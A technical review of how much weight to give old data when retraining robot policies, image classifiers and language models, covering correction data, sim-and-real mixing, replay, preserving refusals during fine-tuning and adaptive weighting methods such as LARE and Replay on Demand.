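Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) put half the weight on corrections for a two-armed robot with humanlike hands in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. They started from π0.5, an openly available model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, and trained it on several marker-pen tasks with 200 demonstrations each. For four tasks, they then collected two rounds of 50 corrections. When a failure seemed likely, the operator returned the robot to a position from the previous five seconds, took over and finished the task.

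Half of each training batch came from the latest round of corrections, and the other half came from the demonstrations and the corrections from earlier rounds. The difference between this scheme and one that gives half the weight to all corrections together matters more with each round. The table compares the two schemes, assuming that all recordings are equally long.

| Round | Corrections so far | Half on latest round: new correction relative to an earlier recording | Half on latest round: total weight on demonstrations | Half on all corrections: correction relative to a demonstration |
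| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 4 times | 50% | 4 times |
| 2 | 100 | 5 times | 40% | 2 times |
| 5 | 250 | 8 times | 25% | 0.8 times |

If the latest round gets half the weight, the first 50 corrections fall from 50% of the objective in round 1 to 10% in round 2. If half the weight is shared among all corrections, the weight of each one shrinks as more arrive, and by round 5 each correction weighs less than each demonstration.

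After each round, Zhu and colleagues restarted from the public π0.5 checkpoint and trained it for 30,000 steps on the enlarged dataset. Each policy therefore learned from all the rounds together, and later rounds could not overwrite what it had learned from earlier ones. Each run took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors. They tested each policy only on its own task, so they did not measure how much of π0.5's general ability survived.

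The success rate for passing the marker between hands rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and 70% after the second. With 20 trials per policy, the second gain was one extra success. The other three tasks reached 100%. On all four tasks, adding corrections worked better than adding the same number of demonstrations, although 100 corrections took about 3.9 hours of human work and 100 demonstrations took 2.0.

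These results support collecting corrections, but they don't support a particular weight, because Zhu and colleagues used half weight throughout. A higher weight would also repeat the corrections more often. In the first round, training at half weight already made about 960,000 draws from 50 corrections. If each correction lasted 30 seconds, or 900 frames, training used every starting frame about 21 times, compared with about 5 times for the demonstrations.

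*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the training schedule used for the winning entry in the simulation round of a garment-folding competition. The program kept the data sources separate and set a sampling rate for each. After every iteration, it multiplied the share of each batch that came from the policy's own attempts by 0.98, so that share halved after about 34 iterations. The sampling rate for the original demonstrations stayed fixed. The program also gave more weight to garments that the policy folded badly, and one that it never folded correctly counted about 20 times as much as one that it always folded correctly.

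Larchenko also returned three times to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and continued training it on all the data collected since. According to Larchenko, this reliably freed the policy from local optima. But the report is a case study with few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the rollbacks or the decaying weights contributed. Training of π*0.6, a successor to π0.5, restarts from one fixed checkpoint at every iteration.

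### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Simulators can easily produce thousands of demonstrations, but they reproduce the appearance and physics of the real world imperfectly. When engineers train on both simulated and real demonstrations, the scarce real ones serve as the new data and the plentiful simulated ones as the old. Here w is therefore the weight on simulated data, although the two papers below apply their weight to the real data. Their main experiments train a policy on both datasets together from the start, so the results are evidence about how to choose weights, but not direct evidence about forgetting.

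Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into a target position using camera images. They combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. For each combination, they tested weighting the two datasets in proportion to their size, and giving the simulated data a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

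| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Successes with the best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture of real and simulated data beat real data alone. The weight mattered most with 10 real demonstrations and less with more simulated data. Removing the last of the real data caused a sudden drop in performance.

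Wei and colleagues then replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics and lighting, which allowed 200 trials per policy. The results were similar, but the best weight on the original simulated data was higher. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the two simulators resembled each other more closely than a simulator resembles the real world. The bias-variance argument also predicts a higher weight when the two distributions are closer. Adding simulated data eventually stopped helping, and only more data from the target environment could raise performance further.

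The policies could tell the two environments apart, so they didn't have to settle on one compromise for both. A simple classifier could identify the environment perfectly from the network's encoding of observations, and with 74–93% accuracy from the network's final layer. Performance fell when Wei and colleagues made the simulated images match the target environment exactly but left the physics different, and it recovered when they added a label identifying the environment.

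### Narrowing the search for a weight

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three harder tasks, each with 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones. When the target was a second simulator, the best results consistently came from giving the simulated data a weight between 0.7 and 0.984, the weight it has when the two datasets are pooled. On a real robot, they tried three weights in this range and ran 30 trials of each policy.

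| Task | Real data alone | w = 0.984 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a nut | 11 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Putting away a mug | 8 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Hanging up a mug | 6 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

No weight was best for all three tasks. Chance may explain some of the differences, since the number of successes in 30 trials typically varies by about three for a policy that works half the time.

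Lei and colleagues derive a range of weights to try from n, the number of real demonstrations, and m, the number of simulated ones. The lowest weight on the real data is n/(n + m), which is equivalent to pooling the two datasets. The highest is √(n/m) if m is more than five times n. Otherwise, the engineer sets the highest weight by deciding how much more a real demonstration should count than a simulated one, and Lei and colleagues suggest a setting that amounts to four times as much. The table gives the range as weights on the simulated data.

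| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Range to search for w | Most that a real demonstration counts, relative to a simulated one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.94–0.997 | 18 times |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.87–0.984 | 9 times |
| 50 | 500 | 0.68–0.91 | 5 times |
| 50 | 100 | 0.33–0.67 | 4 times |

In further simulated experiments with the combinations in the first, third and fourth rows, the best weight fell within the predicted range. The predicted range for 50 and 3,000 demonstrations is narrower than the range that worked in the main experiments, which extended down to 0.7. Lei and colleagues advise putting more weight on the real data when the two environments differ a lot, but give no formula for how much.

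For 200 demonstrations and 50 corrections, the rule gives a w between 0.5 and 0.8. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5, the value in this range that favours corrections most. The range is only a rough guide, because Lei and colleagues did not test the rule on corrections, which come from situations where a policy was failing.

Tuning the weight may also matter less than how the network represents the two datasets. Lei and colleagues studied this in a small artificial problem, separately varying the weight and the distance between the two datasets' inputs. The distance explained about 50% of the variation in the final loss, and the weight about 20%. Changing the weight made almost no difference when the inputs overlapped completely or lay far apart. The best results came when the datasets were close enough for the network to transfer what it learned but different enough to tell apart.

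Those percentages depend on the ranges of values tested. In a full-sized network, the weight also changes how the network represents the data, so 20% isn't a general estimate of its importance. But the robot experiments support the broader point. With the best weight for each task, ordinary mixing averaged about 15 successes in 30 trials. Adding an environment label and training the network to represent the two datasets in more similar ways raised the average to 21.

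Both groups also compared mixing with training on one dataset and then the other, which is closer to the usual retraining problem. Wei and colleagues found that mixing worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards, and that fine-tuning a mixed policy further on real data brought no consistent gain. Lei and colleagues ran the comparison between two simulators, where mixing raised the success rate from 77% to 92.5% for fitting the nut, from 21.5% to 49.5% for putting away the mug and from 22.5% to 26% for hanging it up. Forgetting the first stage's training may explain part of these gaps, but the comparisons measured success only in the target environment, where a policy that overfitted the 50 target demonstrations would also have done worse.

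## Keeping general abilities and safe behaviour when a language model is fine-tuned

After pretraining, developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a language model to answer questions, reason before answering and refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning on new data, such as medical questions or customer emails, can damage any of these abilities, as well as the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The damage can go unnoticed because each ability needs its own test. Standard exams and reading tests measure general abilities, and difficult problems measure reasoning. Refusals need two tests, one for how often the model answers harmful requests and one for how often it refuses harmless ones.

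Different kinds of old data preserve different behaviours. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public, on new data mixed with three kinds of replay: examples written by the original model, long reasoning traces, and part of the original instruction-following data. The mixed loss then has several old-data terms, and one of them can have too little weight even if their total weight seems large enough.

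### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

OpenAI ran into this problem when it turned GPT-3, a general language model, into InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on customers' prompts to make the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly. A KL penalty discouraged drift from the fine-tuned version that this training started with.

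People preferred the new answers, but scores on several standard tests fell. The researchers worried that such losses would give people a reason to keep using more capable models that ignored their intentions. Their remedy was to train on GPT-3's pretraining text at the same time, by maximising

reward − β × (KL penalty) + γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text)

The last term, −γL_old, is a weighted loss on old data. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. Each test has its own scale.

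| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With the pretraining loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the right ending | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery was weaker without worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and reinforcement learning alone lowered that to 13.1. Adding the pretraining loss raised it only to 15.2.

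The researchers chose γ by trying a range of values on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered once γ reached about 20, while the reward fell as γ rose. They settled on 27.8, which worked for every model size, and human ratings barely depended on the exact value. The usual conversion would give w ≈ 0.97, but that figure means little here because the reward term is a score in arbitrary units and the pretraining term is a log-probability. Doubling every reward would halve the relative influence of the pretraining text, even with γ unchanged.

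The researchers separately chose to use eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which makes p about 0.89. With four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, even with the same γ, because the gradient estimates were noisier. Early experiments with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long, and eight already doubled the training time.

They also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could be used instead of pretraining text. They raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to stop the model from changing on other kinds of text.

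The pretraining loss also had drawbacks, because pretraining text contains patterns that the later training was supposed to remove from the model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's share of truthful and informative answers from 25% to 75% without the pretraining loss and to 69% with it. The smallest model's share rose from 19% to 52% without the pretraining loss, but only to 29% with it.

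The loss term also did not prevent forgetting permanently. When the researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Mixing in safety examples

Refusals make up a tiny part of most training data, but a few hundred examples can have a large effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model, on 20,000 general instructions, and the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000, or 2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture, were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general tests hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without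 safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

LLaMA had never learned to refuse, so this experiment measures how much data it takes to teach the behaviour. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with three models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on seven harmless tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and translation. The models lost some of their ability to refuse. A learning rate ten times higher generally improved accuracy on the task but weakened refusals more, so an engineer who tunes the learning rate only for task accuracy may pick the less safe setting.

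Zhang and colleagues then added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They chose the safety examples from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
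| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |

Accuracy on the tasks generally changed by no more than about two percentage points, though Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 50.3% with random BeaverTails examples. But adding these random examples left all three models less safe than adding none, and adding more made the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the examples. A higher weight on the old-data term is useful only if that term rewards the behaviour the engineer wants to keep.

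The selection method uses the network's internal representations to compare the model's own answer to each harmful request with the refusal in the dataset, and keeps the examples where the two differ most. It only considers examples that pair a harmful instruction with a refusal, so part of its advantage may come from that filter. A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues supports choosing examples where the model's own answer differs from the refusal. They split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered, and gave all of them the same one-sentence refusal as the target. Training on the prompts the model had answered protected it better.

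### When the share of refusals is too high

Too many safety examples make a model refuse requests that only look dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". Zhang and colleagues also found that their safer models generally refused harmless requests more often.

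A loss on refusals alone does not penalise refusing a harmless request, so the training mixture also needs data that does. The share of that data can shrink by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an example from a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers increased the harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and left the number of general examples unchanged. General data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind. They measured these changes on only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of each change is uncertain.

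Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones seem especially useful for reducing needless refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on safety examples alone refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks cut this to 14–17%, but harmful answers on a test of disguised harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one way of choosing the safety examples and from 3.1% to 7.9% with another. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested mixtures of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples that counter needless refusals, and 1,200 of each gave the best balance.

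Once refusal examples are in the training data, their weight matters less than one might expect. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) added the same 47 refusal examples to harmless multilingual training data, either once or as five copies. Compared with SafeGrad, another repair method, both versions raised needless refusals in English by about five percentage points. Five copies also reduced harmful answers in Korean by 2.7 points more than SafeGrad did, but a single copy made no detectable difference. However, the refusal examples came from the same benchmark used for testing, and an automatic classifier judged the answers.

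### Replaying two examples in every 32

Reasoning can be fragile in a way that a test at the end of training does not detect. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied reasoning trained into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The 9-billion-parameter base model already solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems when it reasoned before answering. Sheikh trained one adapter on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. With either adapter, the model then solved about 95% of the problems.

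Sheikh next trained both adapters on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. After one pass through them, the score of the model with repeated solutions had fallen from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other model's score had not changed. Two stress tests ran 20 updates at three times the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles whose target was a bare answer, which rewards skipping the reasoning.

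To test replay, Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with solutions from the earlier training. The table shows the model's accuracy after training with these replayed solutions.

| Stress test | Without replay | With replay | Reduction in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 59.3% | 91.5% | 89% |
| Bare answers | 22.5% | 55.8% | 46% |

A gentler test used 60 updates at the original learning rate. Without replay, the model with repeated solutions lost 13.1 points more than the other model. With replay, the gap was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

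Two examples in 32 is a replay share of 6.25%, but the old data may have had a higher weight, because worked solutions are usually much longer than bare answers. Even so, replay protected much less against the bare answers, probably because this new data directly opposed the habit that replay was meant to preserve.

Each stress test replayed only 40 solutions, which suggests that replay preserved a general way of working rather than the individual texts. Sheikh's other experiments support this. After the stress tests, five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy, as did 20 updates on reasoned answers that contained almost no mathematics. The training in the stress tests had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it, much as with the facts that Palit and colleagues recovered by removing a shared shift.

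The size of the effect is uncertain. When Sheikh repeated the experiment with other solutions and other runs, the damage from the instruction stress test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. The replay result also comes from only one model. Showing the model a new correct solution each time it returned to a problem prevented the damage without replay, so variety in the earlier training can reduce the need for old data later.

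### Replay in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, replay changes the best solution. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as the mixture model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan showed, the target sets the best share of old behaviour, and replay only makes it likely that each batch contains some. If a share α of the target is old behaviour, old and new outputs never overlap and the model has already learned both, the objective is

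β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

where β is the share of old behaviour in the model's own outputs. This is zero at β = α and positive everywhere else.

Individual updates can still miss the old behaviour, because each uses only a small batch of the model's outputs. If β has dropped to 1%, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no old behaviour, in which case the update is based only on the new behaviour. If an average of 5% of each batch comes from stored old examples, old behaviour makes up about 6% of the batch, and the chance of having none falls to 2%.

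To leave the objective unchanged, the training code multiplies each example's contribution by a correction factor, which is the probability the model gives the example divided by the probability of drawing it from the mixed batch. The factor is about 0.17 for old examples and 1.05 for new ones. Old examples appear six times as often, but each counts a sixth as much, so the average gradient stays the same. Their sampling share p rises from 1% to 6%, while their share of the objective w stays at 1%. The factors never exceed 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the stored share of the batch, so no single example can dominate an update.

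All this depends on a target that includes the old behaviour. InstructGPT's reward and KL penalty covered only customers' prompts, so its developers needed a pretraining term that did change the objective. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning while doing at least as well on the new task, which fits the theory. The paper attributes this to training on the model's own outputs, not to the KL penalty. But on SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the largest InstructGPT model lost more from reinforcement learning alone than from supervised fine-tuning.

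*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows how, in practice, a model can fail to relearn old behaviour that is missing from its training batches. In the method studied, the model answers each prompt several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, training has no answer to favour. A model that forgets how to solve a problem may therefore never produce the correct answer it needs to relearn the solution, even though the set of training problems never changes.

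Their remedy stores correct solutions from earlier in the run and adds a supervised loss on them with a coefficient of 0.1. It samples problems with low recent success rates more often. It has no correction factors, so this form of replay does change the objective. They measured forgetting as the best success rate reached so far on each held-out problem minus the current one, averaged over problems. The table shows results for four of their eight settings, in percentage points.

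| Task and model | Accuracy without replay | Accuracy with replay | Forgetting without replay | Forgetting with replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 93.4 | 96.6 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Letter-arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 | 58.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Replay reduced forgetting in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the letter-arithmetic puzzles, where the model without replay had little to forget because it stopped improving within about 150 steps, as the share of training problems with any signal dropped to zero. Replay preserved that signal and nearly doubled the final accuracy. In the mathematics and programming settings, models with replay reached lower peaks on individual problems but kept more of what they had learned.

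Shen and colleagues also compared replay with a KL penalty towards the original model. On mathematics, training with neither method collapsed at the two highest learning rates they tried. The penalty did not reliably prevent this, but training with replay stayed stable. On programming, the original model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, and the penalty preserved most of that ability. The penalty can protect only what the original model could do, while the stored solutions used in replay also cover skills the model learned during the run.

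## Setting weights by rule and adjusting them during training

Most of the old-data weights described so far were constants, and researchers usually found good values by training several times. A fixed rule avoids that search by calculating w from something known in advance, such as the number of tasks. An adaptive method changes the weight, or the choice of old examples, based on measurements made during training.

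### Equal weights and task-count weights

Image classifiers that learn new categories in stages often keep only a small store of old images. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, describe the usual choice as w = 0.5, with equal weight on the average loss over the stored images and the average loss over the new ones. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, instead let the weight grow with the number of tasks. While the network learns its Nth task, they use

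w = 1 − 1/N

The table compares the two rules, assuming that the old tasks share the old-data weight equally.

| Task being learned | Equal weights: new task | Equal weights: each old task | Task-count weights: every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5th | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 10th | 50% | 5.6% | 10% |

The task-count rule suits cases where every task matters equally, because it approximates training on all of them together. However, it gives each image in a small store a large weight. If the tenth task brings 5,000 new images and the store holds 20 images from each of 90 old categories, each stored image counts 25 times as much as a new one at w = 0.9, compared with about three times at w = 0.5. The larger weight makes the network more likely to memorise the stored images. Neither rule depends on how much the network is forgetting.

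### The same weight, different forgetting

A single weight on the old data can protect some old categories much better than others. Tamajo and colleagues sampled 1,200 training stages on two photograph collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They stored 8%, 20% or 40% of the images in every old category and used w = 0.5 throughout. They measured forgetting as the drop in a category's accuracy divided by its accuracy when the network first learned it, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 0.5.

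The average gap between the most and least forgotten categories ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the collection and the stage. The gap between the more and less forgotten halves of the categories was 0.25 to 0.28, so a few outliers don't explain the pattern. In 12% of the stages, the network ended up slightly better at the least forgotten category than when it first learned it.

Tamajo and colleagues examined the gradients of the network's last layer to find out why some categories are forgotten more than others. The best predictor of a category's forgetting was the interference that arises because its stored images give a different gradient from its full set of original images. The rank correlation between this interference and forgetting was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet. Interference from the new categories predicted forgetting less well.

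A higher w can't make the stored images more representative, so it may do little for the worst-affected categories. Separate weights for each category might help more, but an engineer would need something to base them on. The best predictor here requires all the original images, and a system that stores only a few of them no longer has the rest.

### When storage is cheap

Many owners could keep far more old data than these experiments assume. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) note that storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight graphics processors can cost more than $30 an hour. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten categories and varied how many of each category's 500 images they stored, from 20 to 400. They drew each batch from the stored and new images pooled together, so a larger store also meant a higher w. The table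 gives the implied w for the last task.

| Stored images per category | Old-data weight w in the tenth task | Average accuracy, continuing the same network | Average accuracy, retraining from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.26 | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 200 | 0.78 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 300 | 0.84 | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 75.7% | 78.9% |

As the store grew, average accuracy rose but accuracy on each new task fell. One likely cause is the falling weight on the new data. Another is that the network carried its parameters over between tasks, since a network given fresh parameters at the start of each task fitted the training data better. Because the store and w grew together, the sweep doesn't show which w is best for a given store size. An engineer with plenty of stored data could use all of it and still set w lower than pooling would.

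Cho and colleagues adjusted the network's parameters instead of the loss weight. Early in each new task, their method moves the 80% of parameters with the weakest gradient signal halfway back to their previous values, then averages the parameters over the rest of the run. This raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.5% with 200 stored images per category, using about as much computation as ordinary replay.

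### Weighting by the running loss

Li and colleagues tested their automatic rule for setting loss multipliers, called LARE, on the same mixtures of knowledge and mathematics text as their fixed multipliers. The program keeps a running average of the loss on each dataset and makes each multiplier proportional to one over the square root of that average. It then rescales the multipliers so that their average over all tokens is 1. For old data with replay share p, the rule gives

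w = (p/√L_old) / (p/√L_old + (1 − p)/√L_new)

The square root comes from an argument about gradient noise. Li and colleagues prove that, for a simple two-category classifier trained on data with a few wrong labels, the typical size of the noise at the best solution grows with the square root of the loss. Dividing by that square root should therefore make the noise from different datasets about equal. They present this as motivation for the rule, since the proof doesn't cover language models.

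In the mixture with seven times as much knowledge text as mathematics, LARE's multiplier for mathematics ended up about 2.4 times its multiplier for knowledge. Mathematics then made up about 21% of the objective, compared with 9.9% without reweighting. The next table compares LARE with a fixed multiplier of 4, one of the four values above 1 that Li and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the GSM8K score.

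| Optimiser | No reweighting | Fixed multiplier of 4 | LARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 31.30 / 21.91 | 31.83 / 39.20 | 31.40 / 33.66 |
| Muon | 31.40 / 27.67 | 32.07 / 43.29 | 32.24 / 39.80 |
| ActGD, the paper's own | 31.82 / 28.58 | 32.20 / 40.18 | 31.99 / 34.50 |

LARE beat plain mixing on both tests with all three optimisers, but the fixed multiplier beat LARE on both tests with two of them. However, it took several runs to find that 4 was a good multiplier. LARE needs one run and almost no extra computation, so it's a reasonable default for someone who can't run a sweep.

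The rule is less reliable when the data it upweights are already plentiful. With equal amounts of knowledge and mathematics text, it raised mathematics to about 68% of the objective, and MMLU scores fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that also included code, LARE improved all five test scores, raising GSM8K from 29.7 to 46.8. Li and colleagues did not compare it with fixed multipliers at that scale.

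All of these runs trained new models on mixtures, so they don't test LARE as a remedy for forgetting. The formula suggests that LARE would protect old data less as the network forgets it. Suppose half of each batch is old data, and the losses start at 2.0 on the old data and 3.0 on the new. LARE sets w to 0.55. If the old loss then rises to 2.5 while the new loss falls to 2.0, w drops to 0.47.

### Ranking old and new examples together

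Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, use a signal that rises with forgetting. Their method gives each candidate example a score:

- for an old example, its current loss minus its loss under the original model
- for a new example, its current loss minus its loss under a reference model trained on the new data alone until it stopped improving

The first score measures how much the model has forgotten, and the second how much it could still learn. At each step, the program scores twice as many examples as it needs, half of them old and half new, and trains on the half with the highest scores. For example, an old text whose loss has risen from 1.2 to 1.4 scores 0.2. A new text with a loss of 1.9, compared with 1.6 under the reference model, scores 0.3 and ranks above it. An old text whose loss hasn't changed scores 0. Every selected example counts equally in the loss, so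 the replay share is also the old-data weight w.

Replay on Demand automatically adjusts the share of replayed old text during training. The share starts near zero because the model is still identical to the original, so every old example scores zero. In the experiments, it reached 19–32% by the end. The method also replays some kinds of old text more often than others. When a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family was trained on German, the kinds of text it was most prone to forget were replayed up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the stored data would predict. Fixed replay shares reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text forgotten most without replay were still forgotten most. Replay on Demand weakened that pattern considerably.

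The table compares it with the fixed shares that came closest. The last column gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on four groups of tests.

| Model and new data | Replay share | Loss on new data | Rise in old loss | Fall in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 10%, fixed | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 20%, fixed | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
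| Nemotron 12B, legal | 21%, on demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 32%, fixed | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 24%, on demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 17%, fixed | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 16%, on demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

On legal text, the method cut forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed 10% share, while learning the new data equally well. The reduction was only 13% compared with a fixed 20% share, which is close to the share the method arrived at. Thede and colleagues ran each setting once and warn against reading much into small differences, so the 13% reduction could be chance. The result for Nemotron on German is stronger, because the method kept forgetting as low as a fixed 32% share did while learning the new data better.

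Qwen's original training data isn't public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data to the Qwen models. With Replay on Demand, old loss rose less on these models but test accuracy fell more, mostly in reasoning and mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model can lower its loss on unfamiliar replay text partly by learning that text, which doesn't necessarily preserve its earlier abilities.

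A further experiment held the replay share constant at the same average. Choosing old examples by score or at random then made little difference. Retention improved only when the program ranked old and new examples together, which suggests that varying the amount of replay over time matters as well as choosing what to replay.

The method has no replay share to tune, but it gives equal importance to a rise of 0.1 in the loss on an old example and a possible fall of 0.1 on a new one. A model owner who cares more about old abilities could multiply the old scores by a constant, which would then need tuning. Thede and colleagues also calculate that if every token of Nemotron's original training data counted as much as every new token, the old data would weigh about 4,000 times as much as the new, or w ≈ 0.9998. Anyone who wants the model to learn something new must therefore accept somewhat worse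 performance on the old data.

### Spaced repetition

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) schedules training examples with SuperMemo-2, a standard algorithm for spacing flashcard reviews. When an example comes up, the program converts the model's loss on it to a grade from 0 to 5. A grade below 3 makes the example due again at the next step. Otherwise the gap before the next review is 1 step, then 6, and after that the previous gap times an "ease factor". This factor starts at 2.5, rises after a grade of 5 and falls after a grade of 3 or less. An example that always gets a 4 has gaps of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps.

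The schedule applies to both old and new examples. It doesn't set w, because the engineer fixes the maximum share of old data, which was 20% in the main experiments. Atreya and colleagues trained two small language models on recent Wikipedia text and tested them on questions about older and newer versions of the articles.

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B, old questions | Llama 3.2 3B, old questions | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
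| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 54.3% | 50.2% | 77.6% |
| New data alone | 11.7% | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| 20% old data, chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% | 6.8% |
| 20% old data, spaced repetition | 49.0% | 51.6% | 76.7% |

The gains look large, but two of the results are hard to explain. The questions follow the four-option format of MMLU, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 11.7% suggests that the model failed to answer in the expected form, which is different from forgetting the facts. Random replay also harmed mathematics performance far more than no replay did. That result comes from a single training run and conflicts with most other evidence on replay.

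The results across replay shares are also odd, because forgetting normally falls steadily as the share of old data rises. With spaced repetition, TinyLlama scored 49.6% on old questions at a 20% share but only 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Making the grading thresholds 50% more lenient cut accuracy on old code questions from 24.4% to 4.8%.

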